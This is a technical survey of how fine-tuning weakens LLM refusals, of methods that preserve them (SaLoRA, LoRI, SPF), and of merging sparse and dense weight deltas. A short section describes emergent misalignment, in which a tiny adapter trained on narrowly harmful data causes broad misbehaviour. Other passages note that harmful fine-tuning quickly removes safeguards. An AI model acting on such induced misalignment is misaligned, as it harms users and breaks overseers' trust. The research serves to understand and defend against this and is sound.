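Researchers usually give a model the same list of harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. A second model judges the answers, and the share it labels harmful is the harmful-response rate. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when there is no attack. Researchers also need to measure task accuracy and needless refusals of harmless requests. For example, if a repair cuts the harmful-response rate from 30% to 2% but the model now also refuses a quarter of harmless questions, the repair has worked partly by making the model refuse more of everything.

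Ordinary instruction data contain no harmful requests or examples of refusing, so nothing in the training penalises a step that weakens refusals. As with any old task, a step weakens refusals if the new task's gradient points against the gradient of the loss on refusals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tracked both gradients in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gradients mostly pointed in opposing directions, even when the new task was mathematics or programming.

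The damage builds up over many steps. When the same team trained this model on school mathematics problems, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through the data and to 14.5% after twenty. Training it on database queries instead raised the rate to 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after twenty, so some harmless datasets weaken refusals much more than others.

To find the cause, Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of Llama-2-chat-7B to tell harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless material. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifier was more than 10% less accurate at every layer. They conclude that the model no longer produces the internal signals that trigger a refusal. But a classifier fitted to the old representations would also lose accuracy if all the representations had shifted together,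 as in the experiments by Palit and colleagues. Training a new classifier on the fine-tuned model would show whether the information is still there.

### What LoRA does to refusals

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, and tested them on harmful prompts from a collection called AdvBench. The table gives the harmful-response rates for LoRA and for their own variant, SaLoRA:

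| Model | Before | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 | SaLoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 31.7% | 36.5% |

LoRA weakened refusals in all four models. Doubling the rank doubles the number of trained values, but the higher rank weakened refusals less in three of the models. The training data made a larger difference than the rank. At rank 32, Llama-2-chat-7B gave harmful answers to 31.7% of the prompts after training on Alpaca, compared with 5.8% after training on commonsense questions.

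SaLoRA multiplies the output of LoRA's trainable matrices by a fixed matrix:

C = I − U × Uᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The columns of U are the 32 strongest directions in a layer's output on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. Multiplying by C removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds. In two dimensions, if the protected direction is (1, 0) and the adapter would have added (3, 2), it now adds (0, 2).

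After training on the commonsense questions at rank 32, SaLoRA averaged 62.3% on eight tests and LoRA 60.5%, so SaLoRA's lower harmful-response rate (1.4% against 5.8%) did not come from learning less. SaLoRA restricts the directions in which the adapter can change a layer's output, but its updates are still dense. Li and colleagues took the prompts for building U and for testing from the same collection, so SaLoRA may protect less well against other kinds of harmful request.

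Their main comparisons include only LoRA-style methods. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and a set of harmful prompts called HEx-PHI:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful-response rate | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
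| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

With 100 examples, LoRA appears to protect refusals completely, but the model may have hardly changed, because the run lasted only about 20 steps and the product of the matrices LoRA adds starts at zero. Guo and colleagues don't report how well either model learned the Alpaca data. With 5,000 examples, much of this protection disappeared.

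Full fine-tuning was also a poor baseline, because it left the model's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, also for five passes, and recorded a harmful-response rate of only 7.6% on prompts from the same set. They used different data, a smaller learning rate (0.00002 against 0.00005), larger batches and a different judge, any of which could have contributed to the tenfold gap. Density is an unlikely explanation, because neither run used a mask.

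### LoRI: sparse masks inside an adapter

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, tested sparsity more directly. LoRI keeps LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, but fills A with random numbers and never trains it. It trains B in three stages:

1. It trains all of B on the new task.
2. It ranks the entries of B across the whole model by absolute value and makes a mask of the top 10%.
3. It resets B to zero and trains again, changing only the entries in the mask.

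For Llama-3-8B at rank 32, LoRA trains 84 million parameters. LoRI trains 4.4 million, about 0.05% of the model, and a dense version of LoRI without the mask trains 44 million.

The change LoRI makes to the model's weights is probably not sparse. Each row of the change is a mixture of the 32 rows of A, weighted by the 32 numbers in one row of B, so it is zero only if the mask removes all 32 numbers. If the mask removed a random 90% of B's entries, that would happen for 0.9³² ≈ 3% of rows, and LoRI would change about 97% of the weights in the matrix. Real masks are less even, so the true share could be lower.

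To test refusals, the researchers first trained an adapter on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples. They then continued training it on language understanding, mathematics or programming, using that task's own mask. (They trained in sequence because merging separately trained adapters had weakened refusals.)

After safety training alone, the refusal rate on HEx-PHI was 91.6% with LoRA, 92.8% with dense LoRI and 93.8% with sparse LoRI. LoRA forgot much of its safety training during the later tasks, especially language understanding, which has about 170,000 training examples. Dense LoRI retained more, and sparse LoRI retained the most. Even after further training, sparse LoRI refused more often than dense LoRI had after safety training alone.

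The two versions of LoRI differ mainly in the mask, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of sparsity. Smaller steps are unlikely to explain the sparse version's advantage, because the researchers gave it a learning rate ten times as high for single tasks. But the sparse version generally learned the later tasks less well, so some of its advantage may come from learning less.

The researchers attribute the protection to isolation, since the masks for different tasks overlap by only about 1% on average. If that means 1% of all the entries in B, two random 10% masks would overlap by the same amount (0.1 × 0.1). Later training could then change a tenth of the entries that the safety training had used. Even if two masks share no entries, training with them can change the same weights, because each trained entry of B affects a whole row of the delta.

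The results also may not apply to commercial chat models, whose refusals are built into their ordinary weights, whereas Llama-3-8B had learned to refuse through the adapter. The safety score does not measure needless refusals.

Few direct comparisons of sparse and dense updates measure refusals. (Lottery Ticket Adaptation, which confines each task to a sparse mask on the ordinary weights, is covered later with other methods that isolate tasks.) Most of the mask experiments described earlier tested knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Their results make it plausible that a good mask would protect refusals too, but refusals may be easier to lose than those abilities.

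### Do refusals have their own weights?

Freezing the few weights most important to safety may not preserve refusals, because changes to other weights can also weaken them. Several early studies traced safety behaviour to a very small number of neurons, layers or directions, which raised hopes that a mask could protect refusals by freezing a few weights that other tasks didn't need. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of the weights were critical to safety. But limiting changes to these weights did not stop further fine-tuning from undermining safety.

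In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety in directions (combinations of many weights) rather than in single weights, using five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each pretrained model from those of its aligned version (trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests) and took the strongest directions in the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". They repeated the tests with models trained only on safe answers.

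The subspace contained about the same share of harmful and useful updates. If it were specific to safety, harmful training should change the model mainly within it and useful training mainly outside it. Keeping only the part of an update that lay in the strongest directions made both useful and harmful training more effective than keeping the part in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions have a large effect on behaviour in general.

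They then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples to test whether a projection could keep the gain in mathematics and discard the added harmfulness. In Qwen-2.5-3B, keeping only the part of the update in the strongest half of the directions raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 65%, compared with 73% for the whole update. Average harmfulness, scored from 1 to 5, rose from 1.47 to 1.69, compared with 1.99 for the whole update. The projection therefore kept a third of the gain in mathematics and about two-fifths of the added harmfulness. Removing the candidate subspace instead again lowered accuracy and harmfulness together.

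The same study compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, but it can't show whether harmful training reverses the alignment training, because the overlap measure treats an update and its exact opposite as identical.

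These results rule out a simple linear separation, at least with the directions that Ponkshe and colleagues tried, but a mask on individual weights might still be useful. The experiments also used deliberately harmful data, and filtering harm out of a finished update may be harder than preventing accidental damage while a model trains on harmless data.

### Removing the conflict during training

Zhang, Ma and colleagues had more success with a projection applied at every training step. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), works as follows:

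1. It computes the task gradient from a batch of training data and a safety gradient from a single example of a refusal.
2. It multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the total is zero or positive, it uses the task gradient unchanged.
3. If the total is negative, it finds the strongest directions of the safety gradient in each matrix, about ten of them, and removes those directions from the task gradient.

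| Model and task | Harmful-response rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SPF | Task score, ordinary / SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 / 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B, database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6 / 85.1 |

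SPF kept nearly all the learning, so the comparison is close to one at equal learning. It also did more than preserve safety, since Mistral's harmful-response rate after mathematics training was far below the original 23.6%. Removing conflicts could explain why the rate didn't rise, but not why it fell so much. Some of the fall may come from training steps that happen to strengthen refusals, which SPF leaves unchanged. A model this much more cautious could also be refusing harmless requests, so a count of needless refusals would be especially useful.

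The researchers attribute SPF's low cost to the compactness of safety gradients. In Llama, ten directions account for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. But this compactness may have little to do with safety. A matrix's gradient on one example is a sum of rank-one pieces, one per token, so a short example can't have a high-rank gradient. Refusals also tend to use the same few phrases. Measuring the gradient of a short stock reply about something harmless would show whether safety gradients are unusually compact.

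SPF's results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. SPF can work even if the directions it removes affect more than safety, as long as the model can learn the task without them. Because SPF applies its projection during training, the remaining directions can compensate for the removed ones, much as weights trained under a mask can adjust to their frozen neighbours. If part of an update is removed after training, the rest cannot adjust. SPF also recalculates the safety gradient at every step, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used fixed directions.

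Guo and colleagues doubt that conflicting gradients are the main cause of the damage. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 least similar. The harmful-response rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With another ranking method, the rate was 66.7%. Choosing examples with less conflict therefore reduced the damage but did not come close to preventing it.

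Even the least conflicting examples in a dataset may conflict with refusals. Large steps can also do harm when the gradients don't conflict at all, because the old loss is curved. The fall in MMLU suggests that the steps in these runs were large, so curvature may have contributed more than it did in the gentler runs of Zhang, Ma and colleagues.

### A model may still recognise what it no longer refuses

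Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests, but that their late layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They converted the internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

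Refusals were also easy to restore. Training on 10 safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting every answer with a fixed apology reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without changing any weights. This resembles the spurious forgetting described by Zheng and colleagues, in which a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it.

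These repairs could also make the model refuse harmless questions, and an opening apology seems especially likely to do so. Guo and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and reading tests mostly held up after the retraining, though one version of the model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Such tests can miss needless refusals, because a model can pick the right option from a list and still refuse to answer the same question in conversation.

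The evidence that the problem lies in the late layers is weaker. The researchers copied the final layer's internal state at the first word of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the model computes the scores for the next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the preference no matter which layers were damaged.

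They also measured Fisher information on 100 safety examples. After the harmless fine-tuning, its largest value in the last layer's down projection was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. They interpret this as a sign that refusals had become fragile there. The increase could instead be a result of the lost refusals, because their estimate uses the gradient on refusal answers, which grows when the model gives those answers a lower probability.

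If the account is right, freezing the late feed-forward layers might protect refusals while most of the model stays trainable. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and an optimizer that seeks flatter regions of the loss, but neither isolates those layers. The late layers may not always be the cause of forgetting, since Zheng and colleagues reduced it by freezing the bottom layers.

### Broad misbehaviour from a tiny adapter

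Deliberately training a model on harmful examples can remove its safeguards much faster than harmless training weakens them. Training on narrowly harmful data can also change the model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that data, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-one adapter is enough to produce it.

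Training very few parameters changed behaviour a lot, as it did with TinyLoRA's 13. But the update is low-rank, not sparse, so the result doesn't show whether a mask that trains equally few parameters could have the same effect.

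## Do sparse updates from different tasks merge better?

Sparse updates often lose less performance than dense ones when merged, but the merged model usually does much worse on each task than a model fine-tuned for that task alone. Methods that make updates sparse also tend to change their magnitude, and in several experiments the magnitude or the tuning could explain much of the gain.

### Adding deltas together

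The simplest way of merging, called task arithmetic, adds up the deltas of models that started from the same pretrained weights:

merged weights = old weights + λ × (delta 1 + delta 2 + …)

Researchers usually choose the factor λ by trying several values on validation data. With K tasks, λ = 1/K gives the plain average of the fine-tuned models.

The shared starting point is important. The units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch may therefore hold the same feature in different places, and averaging them would mix unrelated features. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain, models fine-tuned from the same weights keep their units in place and also stay close together. If two models are a distance D apart and c is the largest curvature of the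 loss, then

loss of the averaged model ≤ average of the two losses + c × D² / 8

This guarantee is weaker than it seems. Even with a tiny D, the merged model could lose half of the improvement on any one task, because the average on the right-hand side includes a model that never learned that task.

Deltas can conflict when they have opposite signs at the same weight. If one task raises a weight by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.02, the sum is 0.01, which is too small for the first task and in the wrong direction for the second. They can also conflict when their sizes differ. If one task changes a weight by 0.03 and two others hardly change it, averaging shrinks the change to about 0.01. If one model's whole delta is much larger than another's, the sum may be close to the larger one.

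### TIES: trim, elect signs, average

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to reduce both kinds of conflict in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest entries of each delta, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

The method then multiplies the result by λ. This example has three weights and three tasks, and trimming removes the smallest entry of each delta:

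| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Task B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Task C | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| A, trimmed | 0.06 | 0 | −0.04 |
| B, trimmed | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| C, trimmed | −0.03 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − |
| TIES, before scaling | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.045 |
| Plain average | 0.017 | 0.023 | −0.020 |

When updates would move a weight in opposite directions, the TIES election keeps the changes in one direction and discards the rest. Task C's update lowers weight 1 by 0.03, but the merged update raises it by 0.06. The TIES delta is also about 2.6 times as long as the plain average, because the method averages each weight only over the tasks whose changes it kept. Comparing TIES with plain averaging therefore tests a larger update as well as a sparser one.

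Yadav and colleagues merged fully fine-tuned T5 models (on seven language tasks) and CLIP models (on eight image tasks). They tuned λ for task arithmetic and TIES on validation data:

| Model | Individual models | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | One model trained on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 82.8 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
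| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 93.5 |

TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points but stayed 8 to 17 points below the individual models. Its lead depends heavily on tuning. With default factors on ViT-B/32, TIES scored 72.4 and task arithmetic 60.4, but tuning λ reduced the gap to 3.5 points. On T5-base with default factors, task arithmetic led 73.2 to 69.7.

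When the researchers removed one part of TIES at a time, scores fell most without the tuned scale. T5-base's validation score fell from 74.5 to 72.0 without it, and to 73.0 without trimming, the step that makes the deltas sparse. For models trained with (IA)³, which fine-tunes only a few vectors that rescale activations, the score fell from 70.7 to 65.5 without scaling and only to 70.6 without trimming, so trimming contributed almost nothing in that case.

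The choice of signs mattered more. On test data, the merged (IA)³ models scored 66.4 with elected signs and 72.0 with signs taken from a model trained on all eleven tasks at once, compared with an average of 71.4 for the individual models. Better signs could therefore let merged models match individual ones, but in this experiment those signs came from the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

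### DARE: drop at random and rescale

DARE, introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario* (a different team from the one that studied Super Weights), removes entries of a finished delta at random. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes 0.01 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Its expected value stays the same:

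(1 − p) × change / (1 − p) + p × 0 = change

For a given input, the expected output of each layer is therefore also unchanged, but the actual output varies with the random draw. The standard deviation of one entry is √(p / (1 − p)) times its original size, which is 3 times at p = 0.9 and about 10 times at p = 0.99. These errors partly cancel when a layer adds up many products. If 10,000 inputs contribute equally to an output's change, the typical error in that change is 3% at p = 0.9 and 10% at p = 0.99.

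Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the delta entries from many fine-tuned models with little loss in performance. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked well after losing 99%, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion did not. The method needs the entries to be small, typically below 0.002. When the researchers calculated a programming model's delta from a more distant ancestor, many entries exceeded 0.01. Dropping only 10% of that delta's entries lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.41 to zero.

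*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes part of the explanation, arguing that dropping entries at random is enough to preserve performance but isn't necessary. To first order, the loss depends on each parameter's change multiplied by the loss's gradient for that parameter, so an edit can follow a pattern in the changes themselves as long as it is random with respect to those products.

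The expected-value argument also suggests that DARE should do little for task arithmetic. If each delta keeps its expected value, so does the sum. Two opposing changes are less likely to survive at the same weight, but a layer adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so they still tend to cancel in its output. The results for three 13-billion-weight models, fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and code, mostly fit this:

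| Models merged and test | Individual score | Task arithmetic | With DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and mathematics, GSM8K | 64.22 (mathematics) | 66.34 | 66.26 |
| All three, AlpacaEval (instructions) | 67.20 (instructions) | 69.03 | 69.28 |
| Instructions and code, MBPP (programming) | 27.60 (code), 34.00 (instructions) | 32.40 | 33.00 |
| All three, GSM8K | 64.22 (mathematics) | 58.45 | 56.48 |
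| All three, HumanEval | 23.78 (code), 36.59 (instructions) | 18.29 | 23.17 |

Yu and colleagues highlight the first three results as improvements over an individual model, but task arithmetic achieved nearly all of that improvement without DARE. The code model was also a weak baseline, because the instruction model was better at programming. On smaller text-classification models, adding DARE to five merging methods changed the average score by between −0.03% and 0.84%.

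DARE helped TIES more, raising its GSM8K score from 15.77 to 36.16 in a merge of the instruction and mathematics models. But the mathematics model alone scored 64.22, and merging with plain task arithmetic did not lower that score.

### How often do sparse updates collide?

Suppose that each of T tasks changes a random share d of the weights. The chance that at least one other task also changes a given entry of one task's delta is

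1 − (1 − d)^(T − 1)

| Tasks | Density of each update | Share of one task's entries that another task also changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 52% |
| 8 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 86% |
| 20 | 1% | 17% |

With eight tasks at 10% density, more than half of the weights each task changes are also changed by another task. Some of these overlaps are harmless because the changes have the same sign. If signs are random, the chance that at least one of the other seven tasks pushes a weight in the opposite direction is 30% at 10% density and 3.4% at 1%.

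Separate reinforcement learning runs changed more of the same weights than chance would predict, and selecting the largest changes or gradients could also favour the same parts of the model for every task. A method could instead choose a separate set of weights for each task, but even updates that share no weights can conflict, because their effects combine in the model's outputs.

How an update became sparse also matters. A model trained with a mask needs no correction afterward. TIES and DARE, however, trim a dense delta after training, when the remaining entries can no longer adjust to the loss of the others. Rescaling is meant to compensate for this, but the right factor depends on which entries remain. Yu and colleagues kept only the largest 30% of the changes in a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, and it scored 46.70 on GSM8K. When they divided those changes by 0.3, as DARE would,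 the score fell to 0.37. The largest 30% of the entries account for much more than 30% of the update, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the update too large.

### Merging updates that were sparse from training

In *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts*, Arnob, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse updates for 20 language tasks and merged them all. They used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, and up to 10,000 examples per task. For each task, they trained 2.37% of the model's weights, which is a tenth of those that compute queries, keys and values in the attention layers.

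To choose the mask, they score each weight by

score = change so far × current gradient

The method keeps the top 10% of weights in each matrix. At first, all the weights in these layers can change. The method recalculates the mask every 100 steps during the first pass through the data, then keeps it fixed for the remaining four passes.

Arnob and colleagues explain that the rule favours weights whose gradients consistently point in the same direction. But in ordinary gradient descent, a weight moves against its gradient, so consistent gradients give a negative score. As printed, the rule gives higher scores to weights whose next step would partly undo their change. The code may use the opposite sign, or the rule may work for a different reason.

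It did work better than the alternatives. The researchers measured performance with Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between an answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. Before merging, the sparse models averaged 77.54, higher than either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The next table shows the scores after merging. The "new tasks" are ten tasks for which nobody had trained an update:

| Updates merged | Method | The 20 merged tasks | 10 new tasks |
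|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Average | 45.33 | 38.98 |
| Full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 39.40 | 25.31 |
| Full fine-tuning | TIES | 50.21 | 46.16 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | Average | 45.96 | 44.01 |
| Sparse, single weights | Average | 51.44 | 43.09 |
| Sparse, blocks of weights | Average | 50.37 | 43.61 |
| None (one model trained on all 20 tasks) | – | 77.15 | 54.00 |

Sparse updates gave the best merged score on the 20 tasks, but it was still 26 points, or a third, below the individual models' score. On new tasks, they did slightly worse than LoRA and 3 points worse than full fine-tuning merged with TIES. Training on all the tasks together did far better on both the 20 tasks and the new ones.

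The averages in the table are not the same operation. For full fine-tuning and LoRA, Arnob and colleagues divide the sum by 20. For sparse updates, they divide each weight's total by the number of tasks that changed it. A change made by only one task therefore keeps its full size with sparse updates and shrinks to a twentieth with the others. (The printed formula takes a minimum where it needs a maximum, which would leave the sparse changes added up without any division.)

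This difference in scale could explain much of the sparse updates' lead. TIES also divides only by the number of tasks that contribute to a weight, and full fine-tuning merged with TIES came within 1.2 points of the sparse result. The researchers used recommended settings for TIES and task arithmetic and didn't tune them for 20 tasks. If λ was 0.4, the value Yadav and colleagues used when they didn't tune it, task arithmetic would have made the merged delta eight times as large as the average, which might be why it did so badly. Merging the LoRA updates with a tuned factor, or dividing the sparse ones by 20, would show how much of the lead depends on scale.

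Comparisons among sparse updates are fairer, because they all use the same merging rule:

| How the mask scores weights | Individual models | Merged, 20 tasks | Merged, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change × gradient | 77.54 | 51.44 | 43.03 |
| Change × gradient, ignoring the sign | 75.92 | 49.49 | 43.16 |
| Size of gradient | 76.64 | 48.04 | 42.89 |
| Size of change | 77.28 | 47.37 | 36.54 |
| Drop small changes, add large gradients | 76.23 | 46.23 | 43.38 |

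With masks of equal density, the individual models scored within 1.6 points of each other, but the merged models differed by up to 5.2 points. A mask that picks the largest changes was almost the best for individual models but by far the worst for new tasks after merging.

The individual models did best when half of the attention weights were trainable, but the merged model did best when only 10% were. Arnob and colleagues attribute this to more conflicts at higher densities, which is consistent with the collision formula.

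To measure the effect of collisions directly, they reset every weight in the merged model outside one task's mask to its pretrained value. The average score was then about 61.6, which is 20.61% below that of the individual models. Restoring the changes to the other weights lowered it by a further 13.05% of the individual score, to 51.44. Changes to shared weights therefore caused about three-fifths of the total loss, and changes to weights the task had not trained caused the rest.

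More training repaired much of the damage. Training only the merged sparse weights for one pass through data from all 20 tasks raised the score from 51.44 to 69.70, and five passes raised it to 76.45. But this requires collecting all the data in one place, which people often merge models to avoid.

### Trimming each matrix by a different amount

TIES usually trims every task's delta to the same density. TADrop, a method from Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, sets the density separately for each matrix in each delta:

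share to keep = median size of the changes / 95th-percentile size

If the median is 0.001 and the 95th percentile is 0.004, TADrop keeps the largest 25% of entries. It keeps fewer when a small number of large changes dominate the matrix. It then scales the kept entries to restore the delta's original length. An optional step tunes the densities for groups of matrices on 32 validation examples per task.

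Luo and colleagues added TADrop to three merging methods. One of them, EMR-Merging, adds a task-specific adjustment to a shared update, so its scores aren't those of one fixed model for all tasks. These are the average accuracies for eight image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Merging method | Individual models | Without TADrop | TADrop, no data | TADrop, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 91.0 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
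| TIES | 91.0 | 72.7 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| EMR-Merging | 91.0 | 88.7 | 90.7 | 90.8 |

With EMR-Merging, trimming helped only when combined with suitable rescaling. Trimming alone lowered accuracy from 88.7 to 86.8. Rescaling the trimmed delta to its original length raised accuracy to 90.8, while rescaling it by DARE's factor of 1/(1 − p) reduced accuracy to 71.1. Luo and colleagues don't report tuning the scale of each matrix in the untrimmed delta, a control that would show whether the trimming is needed.

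The TADrop paper compares TADrop with uniform trimming at the same overall density. For a larger CLIP model merged by task arithmetic, tuned TADrop scored 86.7, TADrop without data 84.9, uniform trimming 84.3 and no trimming 84.5, compared with 94.4 for individual models. On RoBERTa, a text classifier whose individual models averaged 85.56, tuned TADrop scored 69.78, TADrop without data 68.35 and uniform trimming 68.45. Much of TADrop's advantage over uniform trimming in these results could come from the tuning, since the version without data scored about the same as uniform trimming, though it may have had a different density. With TIES, the version without data kept a lead of 1 to 2 points over uniform trimming.

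For large language models, the gain from TADrop depended on the merging method. Luo and colleagues merged three models with 32 billion weights and tested them on mathematics, science and computer science questions. TADrop raised the average score only from 80.13 to 80.55 with task arithmetic and from 80.47 to 80.67 with TIES, but from 77.55 to 81.74 with EMR-Merging. The best of the three individual models averaged 82.04.

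The same study's results for ViT-B/32 include Localize-and-Stitch, a 2024 method that identifies a subset of weights for each task and merges only those. It averaged 79.9, compared with 72.7 for TIES, but was 11 points below the individual models. A version of AdaMerging, which tunes the merging factors at test time, did slightly better at 81.1. Without runs that match the tuning across methods, it isn't clear how much of Localize-and-Stitch's lead over TIES comes from choosing weights well.

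### Merging supervised and reinforcement-learned deltas

The deltas in most merging experiments come from similar kinds of training. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) merged two very different deltas from the same mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from reinforcement learning. The supervised delta had a norm about 30 times as large, and the two deltas had opposite signs for 44.91% of the weights.

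Yuan and colleagues describe this disagreement as severe interference, but two unrelated deltas would also disagree at about half of their non-zero entries. After they trimmed both deltas to the largest 10%, only 7.1% of the remaining reinforcement learning entries had an opposing supervised change. Most of that drop comes from removing entries, since keeping a random tenth of the supervised delta would have reduced the disagreement from 48.33% to about 4.8%. The actual figure is higher, so the largest changes either overlapped more than chance would predict or disagreed more often.

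Their method, DoTS, keeps the largest 30% of each delta and restores its original length. It then searches for two scaling factors, one per delta, using 64 questions without answers. It looks for factors that make the merged model answer consistently and keep its perplexity low. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Original model | 19.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 44.1 |
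| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Both deltas added, no trimming or tuning | 47.8 |
| Both deltas trimmed and added, no tuning | 48.7 |
| Both deltas added with tuned factors, no trimming | 49.1 |
| DoTS (trimmed, with tuned factors) | 49.3 |

In this case the merged model beat both of its sources, which had learned the same kind of task, but most of the gain came from adding the two dense deltas. Trimming added 0.9 points with fixed factors and 0.2 with tuned ones, a difference too small to interpret from one search. The average varied by more than a point depending on how the 64 questions were selected.

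The large difference in length also did less harm than one might expect. The search scaled the supervised delta by 0.79 and the other by 1.82, which still left the supervised delta about 13 times as long. A short delta can evidently keep its effect when merged with a much longer one, perhaps because the longer one hardly changes the outputs that the shorter one affects.

Standard TIES scored only 37.8 on the same pair, and DARE scored 14.5, below the original model. TIES rose to 48.4 when Yuan and colleagues replaced its trimming step with their own, which restores each delta's length. DARE's low score is consistent with the earlier finding that it fails when changes are large, as they are in the supervised delta.

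## Can two updates interfere if they change different weights?

Two updates can cancel or distort each other's effects even when they change different weights, because a layer adds up the contributions of all its weights and later layers process the result. Keeping each task's changes on separate weights seems to help merging somewhat, but the overlap between two updates doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy a merge will lose.

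### The argument for separate weights

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CABS*, argue for masks that don't overlap. If two masks have no ones in common, at least one of the two deltas is zero at every weight. Multiplying the deltas entry by entry and adding up the products therefore gives zero, which means that they are orthogonal. If A and B are the deltas and a and b their scaling factors, the merged delta has

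squared length = a² × |A|² + b² × |B|² + 2ab × (A · B)

The last term disappears when the deltas are orthogonal. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing *a* adjusts task A with little direct effect on task B, though they concede that orthogonality doesn't guarantee functional separation in a non-linear network.

However, the formula describes the length of the merged delta, not its effect on the model's outputs. In a single linear layer, the contributions of two updates add up whether or not they share weights, so a scales only A's contribution either way.

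CABS prunes the deltas one after another:

1. It divides the first task's delta into blocks of, for example, 128 consecutive weights and keeps the 32 largest changes in each block.
2. It discards the second task's changes to any weight that the first task kept.
3. It keeps the 32 largest remaining changes in each block of the second delta.
4. It scales both deltas and adds them to the pretrained weights.

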